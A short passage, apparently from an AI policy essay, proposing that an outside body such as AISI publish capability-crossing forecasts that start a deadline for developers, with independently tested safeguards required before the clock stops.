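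A forecast such as "in the near future" is also too vague to set a deadline, and a developer that knows a forecast will start its clock has a reason not to publish one. An outside body such as AISI could publish regular forecasts instead, and the clock would start the first time it put the chance of a crossing within six months above 50%. Some of its forecasts would be wrong, so it should also publish how often its past forecasts came true. The clock would stop when the developer had completed safeguards that would work if the capability arrived the next day. Someone has to test those safeguards first, because a developer's announcement that it is ready is no better evidence than its announcement that a model is safe.
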